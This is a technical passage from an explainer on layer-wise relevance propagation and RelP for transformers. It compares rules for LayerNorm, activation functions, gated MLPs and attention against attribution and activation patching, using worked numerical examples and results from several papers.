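Gradient × input, summed over a vector, measures only how the metric responds to changes along that vector's own direction. The last residual stream is normalised before the logits are computed, which makes the gradient in that direction practically zero. The sum over that stream is therefore also practically zero, whatever the value of the metric. The same zero gradient makes attribution patching inaccurate for the residual stream.

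The LN-rule treats the divisor as a constant. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but that is a linear operation and needs no special treatment. For a vector with $N$ coordinates, the relevance is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \tfrac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The divisor itself doesn't appear, because it cancels between numerator and denominator. In RMSNorm there is no mean to subtract, and each coordinate simply keeps its relevance.

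The LN-rule is the same as Nanda's fix for attribution patching, though Ali and colleagues were trying to restore conservation rather than predict the effects of patches. They compared the output score with the sum of the input scores in a sentiment classifier and an image model to confirm that conservation held in practice.

A small example, $y = x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ at $x = (3, 4)$, shows how far the two aims coincide. The length of $x$ is 5, so $y = 0.6$. The gradient is $(0.128, -0.096)$, and multiplying each coordinate by its input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. Under the LN-rule, the coefficients are 1/5 and 0, so the relevances are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. The table compares the predictions for four patches.

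| Patch (3, 4) to | True change in $y$ | Gradient | LN-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.768 | −1.2 |
| (3, 0) | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

The rule is exact in the first row because zero divided by any length is zero, and in the second because the length stays at 5. In the third row, removing the second coordinate shortens the vector from 5 to 3 and raises $y$ to 1. The rule still divides by 5, so it predicts no change, while the gradient is nearly right. The fourth patch only stretches the vector, so normalisation leaves $y$ unchanged. The gradient predicts this correctly, but the rule doesn't. The rule therefore improves the estimate for the coordinate we are reading but misses the other coordinate's effect on $y$ through the length.

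The loss is small when a component makes up little of the stream. Suppose a component's output is perpendicular to everything else in the stream. If it is a tenth as long as the whole stream, removing it shortens the stream by 0.5%, so holding the divisor constant hardly matters. If it is half as long, removing it shortens the stream by 13%, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains by 15%, an increase that the LN-rule leaves out.

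The rule would also give a score of zero to a component that affected the output only by changing the stream's length. Such a component could write in a direction that the logits don't depend on, which would lengthen the stream and shrink every logit difference. Nanda's condition that the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything excludes such cases. When a patch replaces the whole stream, the rule is exact only if the two prompts' streams have the same length. Equal length is a reasonable approximation for matched prompts that differ by one name, and one can check it by comparing the divisors from the two forward passes that attribution patching and RelP already run.

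### Activation functions

Ali and colleagues changed only attention and LayerNorm, and used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions. But GELU and SiLU also break conservation. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) credits the fix for this to Eberle's 2022 work. According to Arras and colleagues, Eberle and others published the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer, including the MLP's activation functions, in 2023.

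The identity rule solves this by passing relevance through an activation function unchanged. GELU computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and SiLU computes $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Holding $\Phi(z)$ or $\sigma(z)$ constant implements the rule.

At an input of 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, so SiLU's output is 1.76. SiLU's slope there is 1.091, so gradient × input gives the input a relevance of 2.18, which is 24% more than the output. At −2, the output is −0.24 but the slope is −0.091, so gradient × input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. In both cases, the identity rule gives the input the same relevance as the output.

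For predicting patches, the comparison is more mixed.

| Patch | True change in SiLU | Gradient | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | +1.10 | +1.09 | +0.88 |
| 2 to 1 | −1.03 | −1.09 | −0.88 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −1.76 |
| 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −4.36 | −3.52 |
| −2 to 2 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |

Each method predicts the effect of a patch from a straight line through the current point on SiLU's curve, here at an input of 2. The gradient's line is the tangent, which follows the curve closely near 2. The rule's line passes through the current point and the origin, so it is less accurate near 2 but exact at zero. Below zero, SiLU flattens out and stays slightly negative, while both lines keep falling. At −2 the true change is −2.00, and both methods greatly overestimate its size, though the rule's estimate is closer. The rule is more accurate than the gradient when the patch takes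 the input below about 0.6.

The last row reverses the patch in the row above it. The true change has the same size, but the rule's estimate falls from 3.52 to 0.48. At −2 the neuron is nearly switched off, so the rule multiplies any change in its input by only 0.12. A component that switches a neuron off between the original prompt and the patch prompt will therefore score much higher than one that switches a similar neuron on. The gradient does even worse here, predicting a decrease. For smaller patches the rule can also get the sign wrong. If the input rises from −2 to −1, the rule predicts a rise of 0.12, but SiLU falls by 0.03 because its curve dips slightly on the negative side.

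These numbers make it a little puzzling that the identity rule should help. An attention head supplies only part of a neuron's input, so patching one head usually changes that input by a small amount, and for small changes the tangent is more accurate. The rule may help because its coefficients are better behaved when multiplied across many layers. Its coefficient is the sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1, while SiLU's slope ranges from about −0.10 to 1.10 and changes twice as fast around zero. Under the rule, a signal passing backward through an activation function can shrink but can't grow or change sign. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran only one combination of rules for each model family, so their experiments don't test this explanation. Running RelP on GPT-2 or Pythia with only the normalisation divisor held constant would show how much the identity rule contributes.

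The rule chosen for a neuron's activation function doesn't affect that neuron's own score. Arora and colleagues attach the score to the neuron's value after the nonlinearity, just before the down-projection, so only the layers after it affect the coefficient. The identity rule matters for upstream components whose influence passes through the neuron.

Arras and colleagues write the factor as $g(z)/z$, which is undefined when the input is exactly zero. They propose treating the output as a constant there, which makes the coefficient zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) instead uses the function's slope at zero, which is 0.5 for SiLU. The choice doesn't affect a heatmap, because an activation of zero has no relevance either way, but it can affect RelP. If a patch raises SiLU's input from 0 to 2, the output rises by 1.76. RelP predicts a rise of 1 with a coefficient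 of 0.5, and no change with a coefficient of zero. Detaching the sigmoid directly, as in the code above, gives 0.5 without a special case.

### Gated MLPs

Both branches of a gated MLP read the same normalised stream. Once the identity rule holds the activation factor constant, the neurons' values are

$$h(x) = s \odot W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x$$

where $s$ is the vector of constant factors. Everything here is linear except the product, and the product makes gradient × input count the output twice. Arora and colleagues give a short proof. Scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales both branches, so the output grows by $\alpha^2$:

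$$h(\alpha x) = \alpha^2\,h(x)$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $\alpha$. On the left, the chain rule gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial h/\partial x_i$, evaluated at $\alpha x$. On the right, the derivative is $2\alpha\,h(x)$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = 2\,h(x)$$

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions of degree 2. For degree $k$, the factor of 2 becomes $k$. A linear layer without a bias has degree 1, so gradient × input conserves relevance there. Normalisation has degree 0 if we ignore $\epsilon$, so gradient × input sums to zero there, which is the collapse that Ali and colleagues found.

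Every gated MLP along a path from a component to the output doubles that path's contribution, so the contribution of a path through ten of them is multiplied by 1,024. Paths that bypass the MLPs through the residual stream aren't doubled, so the excess also distorts comparisons between components.

The half-rule corrects this by halving the gradient through the product. If the branches have values $a$ and $b$, the gradient for $a$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}b$ times the gradient of the product, and the relevance of $a$ is half that of the product. The same holds for $b$, so the two branches together receive all of the product's relevance. The rule comes from earlier work on LSTMs, which are older recurrent networks that also use gates. Arora and colleagues conclude that, with this rule, relevance adds up to the output after a single backward pass.

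Another option, which Arras and colleagues call the signal-take-all rule, is to detach the gate and give all the relevance to the other branch. Holding each branch constant in turn gives two sets of coefficients, and the half-rule uses their averages. Suppose the gate branch is 2 after its activation function and the value branch is 3, so their product is 6.

| Patch (gate, value) to | True change | Gradient | Half-rule | Gate held constant |
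|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −6 | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| (2, 0) | −6 | −6 | −3 | −6 |
| (0, 3) | −6 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| (1.8, 2.7) | −1.14 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The half-rule gives the true effect in the first row, where the patch removes an upstream component that supplies all of both branches. It gives half the true effect when the patch removes only one branch. In a real MLP, every upstream component can reach both branches, but its output may align with the weights of one branch and hardly at all with those of the other.

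The last row matters more in practice, because a single head or neuron usually supplies only a fraction of either branch. Let that fraction be $p$ in both. Removing the component changes the product by $-6(2p - p^2)$, while the gradient predicts $-12p$ and the half-rule predicts $-6p$. At $p = 1$ the half-rule is exact. At $p = 0.1$, the case in the table, the gradient is off by 5% and the half-rule by almost half. The two errors are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the half-rule is the better predictor only for components that supply more than half of the MLP's input. This is more likely to be true of a whole residual stream than of a single head.

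As with the products that You, Zeng and colleagues considered, no rule can both conserve relevance and match every removal effect. If ten components each supply a tenth of both branches and the product is 6, removing any one of them changes the product by −1.14. The ten removal effects therefore total −11.4, whereas a rule that conserves relevance has only 6 to distribute.

The half-rule halves only the effects that pass through a gated MLP, and halves them again at each further one. Because it doesn't scale every component's score equally, it can change their ranking and their correlation with activation patching. A head that writes directly to the logits keeps its full score, while an equally important head that acts through two later MLPs can be scored at about a quarter of its true effect. Researchers using RelP on Llama or Qwen models may therefore want to run activation patching on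 early components that score just below their cutoff. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the half-rule to every gated model they tested, so their results don't show whether leaving it out would have improved the estimates.

### Rules by model family

The choice of rules depends largely on the architecture, since the half-rule applies only to models with gates. The table lists what RelP holds constant or halves in each of three papers.

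| Paper | Models | Normalisation divisor constant | Activation factor constant | Gated product halved | Attention weights constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | yes | yes | no gates | no |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | yes | yes | no gates | no |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Qwen2-0.5B and 7B | yes | yes | yes | no |
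| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Li and Subramani | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-2-1B | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use different settings for Gemma 2 2B than Li and Subramani do. The two papers' RelP scores for the model therefore come from different backward passes and shouldn't be compared as though the method were the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule for attention in their overview, which could lead readers to assume that they used it.

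Papers can also differ in which prompt they take the constants from. Li and Subramani patch activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. They compute the backward pass on the corrupted prompt, so the sigmoids and divisors they hold constant come from that prompt. As the SiLU example showed, swapping the two prompts can change a score by a factor of seven even when the true effects are equal in size, so a description of a RelP experiment is incomplete unless it specifies which prompt the constants come from.

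Rezaei Jafari and colleagues count the need to choose rules as a limitation, because attribution patching works on any differentiable model without such choices. Each new kind of layer requires a decision about what to hold constant, although existing rules often carry over. *MambaLRP* (2024), an earlier paper by Rezaei Jafari and three co-authors, extended LRP to Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running state. At each token, the model multiplies the previous state by one matrix and the new input by another, then adds the results. Both matrices depend on the input, but the LRP rule treats them as fixed weights. If the previous state contributes 4 to a coordinate of the new state and the current input contributes 1, they receive 80% and 20% of that coordinate's relevance. *MambaLRP* uses the identity rule unchanged for Mamba's SiLU functions and the half-rule unchanged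 for its multiplicative gates.

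## Choosing how to treat attention

An attention head multiplies twice, queries by keys before the softmax and weights by values after it. For a query position $q$, a key position $k$ and key vectors of length $d$,

$$S_{qk} = \frac{Q_q^\top K_k}{\sqrt d}, \qquad A_{qk} = \frac{e^{S_{qk}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{S_{qk'}}}, \qquad O_q = \sum_k A_{qk} V_k$$

An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing what the head copies, through the values, or where it attends, through the queries and keys. Every version of LRP for transformers sends relevance back through the values, but the versions differ in how much they send to the queries and keys.

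### Three backward passes through a head

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, which turns the head into a linear layer with weights $A_{qk}$. They call this the AH-rule, for attention head, and later papers call it CP-LRP. For coordinate $p$ of the values,

$$R(V_{kp}) = \sum_q \frac{A_{qk}V_{kp}}{O_{qp}}\,R(O_{qp}), \qquad R(Q) = R(K) = 0$$

Their reason was conservation. If the gradient flows through both the weights and the values, gradient × input gives a head's inputs more or less relevance than its output had, and they derived the difference:

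$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_q R(O_q) + 2\sum_q \mathrm{Cov}_q(S, V)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial O_q}$$

The covariance is taken over key positions, weighted by attention. It is rarely zero because a head computes its scores and values from the same vectors. As a result, the explanation gives some heads too much or too little weight.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this avoids the nonlinear part of attention instead of explaining it. Their method splits the relevance equally between weights and values:

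$$R(A_{qk}) = \frac12\sum_p \frac{A_{qk}V_{kp}}{O_{qp}}\,R(O_{qp}), \qquad R(V_{kp}) = \frac12\sum_q \frac{A_{qk}V_{kp}}{O_{qp}}\,R(O_{qp})$$

The weights' half then passes through the softmax by a rule that is equivalent to gradient × input for that step,

$$R(S_{qk}) = S_{qk}\Big(R(A_{qk}) - A_{qk}\sum_{k'} R(A_{qk'})\Big)$$

and a second equal split divides what arrives at the scores between queries and keys.

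The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues think it shouldn't. When all $N$ scores are zero, a softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each key, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They treat that part as a hidden bias, which absorbs relevance as the biases of linear layers do. Most earlier attempts to make the softmax conserve relevance were numerically unstable.

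Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made no change to attention in their RelP experiments, so their coefficient there is the ordinary gradient. In code the choices differ very little:

```python
def half(p):                      # same value, half the gradient
    return 0.5 * p + 0.5 * p.detach()

# Attention weights constant
out = softmax(Q @ K.T / d**0.5).detach() @ V

# AttnLRP
out = half(softmax(half(Q @ K.T) / d**0.5) @ V)

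# Ordinary gradient
out = softmax(Q @ K.T / d**0.5) @ V
```

Arras and colleagues proved that the halved version gives AttnLRP's relevances.

Suppose a head in the IOI task attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.9 and to "John" with a weight of 0.1, so their pre-softmax scores differ by about 2.2. Copying "Mary" adds 1 to the metric per unit of weight and copying "John" subtracts 1, so the head contributes 0.8. Its relevance is distributed as follows.

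| Rule | Values | Queries | Keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights constant | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.59 |

The gradient's excess of 0.79 is the covariance term. AttnLRP passes a relevance of 0.4 to the attention weights, and the softmax's hidden bias absorbs about half of that.

For RelP, the more important comparison is between the predicted effects of patches.

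| Patch | True change | Weights constant | AttnLRP | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the two names swap | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Query changes so that the weights swap | −1.6 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
| Query changes so that the score gap shrinks by 0.1 | −0.019 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.018 |
| Weights and values both swap | 0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −2.4 |

Holding the attention weights constant gives the exact effect when only the values change, but misses the whole effect when only the query changes. The gradient is right for the values and for small changes to the query, but it underestimates the effect of the large query change because the softmax is nearly saturated. AttnLRP halves the effect of the values. For the query, it gives a quarter of the gradient's estimate, because a path through the query crosses two products and AttnLRP halves the result at each. In the last row,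 the two changes cancel, and every rule predicts a drop that doesn't happen.

Some heads in the IOI circuit steer the name movers by changing the name movers' queries, as the second row describes. If the attention weights are held constant, these heads get no credit for this effect, and neither do the earlier heads that detect the repeated name and act through them. Both groups can still receive scores for other effects, such as writing directly to the logits, but a circuit built from those scores could leave out the mechanism that chooses between the names.

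### Equal splits depend on the order of multiplication

You et al. prove that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. In their example, the product of 2, 3 and 4, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives attributions that depend on the order of multiplication. Gradient × input gives each factor 24 in either order. This is the true effect of removing that factor, because a product is linear in each of its factors. The result favours the ordinary gradient for predicting the effect of removing a single factor, though the gradient × input scores add up to three times the output.

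To test whether the order of multiplication matters in attention, You et al. removed the softmax, so that the remaining product, $QK^\top V$, could be computed as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. They built a one-layer network for each order, with identical weights, and both classified 14 × 14 versions of the MNIST digits with 85% accuracy. They compared each method's pixel scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the predicted class's logit changes when one pixel is set to zero.

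| Method | Correlation between the two networks | With leave-one-out, first network | With leave-one-out, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

AttnLRP's scores change with the order, but they are close to useless as estimates of leave-one-out in both networks, so the order can't be the main reason the estimates are poor. Integrated gradients satisfies the invariance requirement perfectly, yet its scores correlate negatively with leave-one-out. The test didn't include the version with constant weights.

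The result also has limited practical relevance, because the softmax between the two products in an ordinary transformer prevents regrouping them. But the example shows that an equal split reflects how the computation is written, and that there is no deeper reason to assign half to each factor.

The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores leaves its weights unchanged but changes how AttnLRP divides relevance among the scores. In the IOI example, if the scores for "Mary" and "John" are 2.2 and 0, the score for "Mary" receives all of the relevance that comes through the softmax, but if they are 0 and −2.2, the score for "John" receives it all. This affects heatmaps more than RelP, because the propagation coefficients are the same for both pairs of scores.

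### Which version explains input tokens better

You and colleagues also compared the two LRP versions in BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer that reads text in both directions, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The reviews came from two datasets: SST, which consists of short sentences, and IMDB, which consists of much longer reviews. To compute the leave-one-out score, they masked one token at a time and recorded how the predicted class's logit changed.

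They also removed tokens cumulatively. If an explanation is good, removing the least relevant tokens first should leave the output high, and removing the most relevant first should lower it quickly. The last column is the difference between these two results.

| Dataset | Ranking | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference |
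|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST | Weights constant | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | Weights constant | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

On SST, holding the attention weights constant more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out. You and colleagues summarise the deletion results as a win for AttnLRP, but their figures support this only on SST, and only for deleting the most relevant tokens first or for the difference between the two deletion orders. On IMDB, holding the weights constant does better on every measure, though its lead in correlation is only 0.01.

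The IMDB rows also show that leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. Ranking tokens by their true individual effects gives a difference of 3.14, less than half the difference either LRP version achieves. A long review usually expresses its opinion many times, so removing one word hardly changes the classification, even if the words together matter a great deal. A method can therefore identify the important words and still correlate poorly with leave-one-out.

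You et al. doubted the softmax rule because it relies on a linear approximation that can be inaccurate when attention is spread evenly over many tokens. They tested this by starting from AttnLRP and holding the attention weights constant in only some layers. The table gives the correlation with leave-one-out.

| Layers with constant weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
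| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that constant weights help most in the middle and late layers. This is clear on SST, where making the weights constant in layers 7–12 alone is slightly better than doing so in all twelve, and layer 10 gives the largest gain of any single layer, from 0.22 to 0.32. On IMDB, however, the best results come from changing the first seven to nine layers, and changing only the last two makes the correlation worse. The deletion tests on IMDB do favour constant weights in late layers, with the difference rising from 6.36 to 6.73 when layers 7–12 change. On SST, the deletion results are too erratic to support a recommendation. Holding the weights constant in layers 2–12 gives a difference of 0.98, but including layer 1 lowers it to 0.79, a much larger drop than AttnLRP's lead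 of 0.04 over the fully constant version.

Arras and colleagues provide a second comparison with their agreement benchmark. The LRP version that beat gradient × input on this benchmark held attention weights constant, and they also ran AttnLRP on the same sentences. The table again gives the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Weights constant | AttnLRP |
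|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| BERT-large | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 88.5 |

AttnLRP is better in BERT and Llama and worse in GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues say they don't understand why. The type of positional encoding doesn't explain it, since BERT and GPT-2 both add learned position vectors at the input but give opposite results. Part of the Llama gap may come from its gated MLPs instead of attention, because the two LRP versions use different rules for products, and gated MLPs, like attention, contain products. BERT has no gates, so its gap of eight or nine points must come from attention.

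The two studies thus get opposite results for BERT-base. Treating attention weights as constant does better for sentiment on SST, while AttnLRP does better for agreement. The studies differ in how they evaluate scores as well as in task. You et al. compare scores with the effect of deleting a token, while Arras et al. check whether the scores pick out the word that should matter grammatically. To make a verb agree, a model has to find its subject among other nouns, which depends on where it attends. That could explain why AttnLRP, which tracks attention, does better in BERT, but it would also predict that AttnLRP does better in GPT-2, and it doesn't.

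### Relevance for positions

A transformer needs positional encoding to represent the order of its tokens, because attention alone treats them as an unordered set. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens.

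*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that LRP methods lose part of the explanation by assigning relevance only to tokens. When a model adds a position vector to a token embedding, the paper uses the ε-rule to divide the relevance of the sum between the two.

For rotary encoding, they give each position half the relevance of its rotated query plus half that of its rotated key, in every layer. They then add the positive parts of these scores to the positive part of the token's own score. If attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the rotary version only works with a method such as AttnLRP that gives them some.

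Adding positional relevance to AttnLRP reduced error on LLaMA models in tests that add or remove tokens in order of relevance. In LLaMA 2 7B, fine-tuned on IMDB, error on the generation test fell from 7.63 to 6.52. In LLaMA 3 8B without fine-tuning, error fell from 66.4 to 61.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 41.7 to 40.5 on next-token prediction. Positional scores alone worked about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that the discarded relevance contains useful information.

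The size of the gain is less certain. Bakish and colleagues report a 51% improvement for the small model Tiny-LLaMA, but that is for the positions-only variant. The full method reduces error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. How they combine layers also matters. In LLaMA 2 7B, their main score for the generation test is 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. Without the step that collects positive contributions separately from each layer, the score is 0.759, so including positional relevance can give worse results than leaving it out if the layers are combined differently.

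Their theoretical example is also weaker than it looks. They describe a model whose output depends only on position, so existing rules assign every token zero relevance. But all the values in that model are identical, and the calculation leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would sum to one, so the head would output the same value regardless of position, and zero relevance would be correct.

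Positional relevance has little effect on RelP, which multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the original and patch inputs. These inputs normally have the same length and line up token by token, so their positional encodings are identical and the difference between them is zero.

### When several tokens carry the same information

Keeping the gradient through the softmax captures how components redirect attention, but that gradient can be misleadingly small. One cause is attention saturating on one token. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe another, which they call attention self-repair, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

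Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that both have a value of 1, and ignores a third token with a value of 0. Lowering the score of the first token moves its weight to the second, which supplies the same value, so the output hardly changes. Only lowering both scores moves attention to the third token. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the weight on token $k$. The gradient with respect to a score is then

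$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial S_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If every token with substantial weight contributes equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero. The remaining terms involve tokens with almost no weight, so the gradient nearly vanishes even though the attention matters.

Edin and colleagues address this by recomputing the softmax during the backward pass at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a number $T$ greater than 1. This spreads the weights more evenly, so tokens that the head ignores count for more in the formula. They use $T = 2$, which they chose based on results with Gemma 2 2B on two of their datasets.

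With scores of 5, 5 and 0 for the three tokens, one can work out how much difference this makes.

| Change | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Weights flattened with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score falls to 0 | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.09 |
| First and second scores both fall to 0 | −0.33 | −0.017 | −0.19 |

The modified pass is much closer when both scores change and much worse when only one does. Which case applies depends on the patch. Patching one token's key changes one score, and activation patching would correctly show almost no effect. Patching the query can change all the scores at once. Edin and colleagues always assume the joint case and acknowledge that this is naive, since a component in an early layer may affect some of the interacting scores but not others.

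To see how often self-repair occurs, they searched the most important 1% of attention weights for heads that attend to several tokens with nearly equal gradients. They found cases in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

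Their full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), combines the temperature change with two familiar rules. It holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradient at all three products (query times key, attention weights times values, and the gate in the MLP). GIM therefore closely resembles AttnLRP, except that it flattens the softmax and keeps the ordinary gradient for activation functions.

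Edin and colleagues compared GIM and AttnLRP on input tokens, using three Llama and two Qwen models on six datasets. They used two measures: comprehensiveness, which is how much the output falls when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, and sufficiency, which is how little it falls when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced. On comprehensiveness, GIM scores better in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, AttnLRP scores better in nine, and the two tie to two decimals in four. On sufficiency, GIM scores better in 21 and AttnLRP in five, again with four ties. Most gaps are small, such as 0.69 against 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B on the question-answering dataset BoolQ. Edin and colleagues report no results for constant attention weights.

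Removing one part of GIM at a time suggests that the temperature change, its fix for self-repair, contributes least. For the same model and dataset, comprehensiveness falls from 0.69 to 0.36 without the constant divisor and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the temperature change. Removing the temperature change raises the score from 0.51 to 0.62 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, but lowers it from 0.63 to 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-3B on hate speech, so the change helps in some settings. The halving result is for whole tokens, and replacing a token usually changes both factors of a product. The result also doesn't isolate attention, because the test removed the halving from the gates too.

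GIM's results on circuits are more impressive. Edin and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the connections between components, built circuits of increasing size and measured the area under the faithfulness curve. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary gradient and 1.56 for the better of two integrated-gradients versions. On IOI in GPT-2, where it was feasible to patch every connection directly, patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24.

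This measure gives higher scores to circuits that exceed the full model's performance. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that match the full model, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients. The circuit comparison included no LRP method, and Edin and colleagues ran their ablations only on token attribution, so it is unclear how much of the gain on circuits comes from the treatment of attention.

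### What to use for tokens and for components

For explaining input tokens, the model family is a better guide to treating attention than the depth of the layer. AttnLRP or GIM is the natural starting point for Llama models, and holding the attention weights constant is the natural starting point for GPT-2. For BERT, the choice depends on the task and on what the scores are meant to predict. The evidence for holding the weights constant in late layers comes mostly from SST, and the leave-one-out results on IMDB contradict it. There is even less evidence for You et al.'s suggestion that AttnLRP's rules may be preferable in early layers. Restoring those rules in layers 1–6, while holding the weights constant in later layers, improves the correlation by 0.03 on SST and not at all on IMDB.

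Advice about tokens doesn't carry over to components, because removing a token removes both its key and its value, while a component may only redirect a later head's query. The name movers in GPT-2 Small are in its late layers, so holding late attention constant, as the SST result suggests, would miss the effect of earlier heads on where the name movers attend. For circuits in which attention differs between the two prompts, the ordinary gradient that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept is the safer default. If saturated queries and keys are a concern, Kramár and colleagues' exact recomputation of the softmax addresses them more directly than any LRP rule.

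Holding the attention weights constant suits the narrower question of what information moves through the model given where its heads attend. In their work on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Arora and colleagues can identify neurons whose output later heads copy, but they will miss neurons that matter only because they change where a later head attends. RelP's two forward passes already compute both sets of attention weights, so one can check how much they differ before deciding to ignore the difference.

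The choice of rule matters most for early components, whose effects pass through many later heads. AttnLRP halves an effect each time it passes through a head's values, so a component that acts through the values of three later heads in turn keeps an eighth of its score on that path. The three rules give identical coefficients for anything after the last attention layer, including the last MLP's neurons and the outputs of the last heads.

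## Scoring components and checking the scores against activation patching

Once the rules are in place, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define a component's score as

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^\top \rho_n(x_{\text{orig}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_n$ holds one coefficient for each hidden dimension of component $n$, and the average runs over the prompt pairs.

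### From two prompts to a ranking

1. Choose the prompt pairs and a metric. The prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens, because the method subtracts their activations position by position.
2. Run the model on the patch input and store the activations of every component of interest.
3. Run the modified model on the original input, store the same activations and compute the metric.
4. Run the backward pass from the metric. Automatic differentiation now returns $\rho_n$ where it would have returned the gradient.
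5. Subtract the original activation from the patch activation, multiply by $\rho_n$ and sum over hidden dimensions. This leaves one number per component and token position.
6. Average over the prompt pairs and rank the components by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign.

For one prompt pair and one component, in outline:

```python
_, patch_act = run(model, patch_ids)              # first forward pass
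logits, orig_act = run(relp_model, orig_ids)      # second forward pass
metric = logits[0, -1, right] - logits[0, -1, wrong]
rho = torch.autograd.grad(metric, orig_act)[0]    # backward pass
score = ((patch_act - orig_act) * rho).sum(dim=-1)
```

A logit difference suits LRP better than a log probability, because it is linear in the logits and so conserves relevance from the first step. Li and Subramani use the log probability of the correct answer. With two logits, 2 for the correct answer and 0 for the other, the log probability is −0.13, but multiplying each logit by its gradient and adding the results gives +0.24. The scores can still be useful, but their total no longer has a simple meaning.

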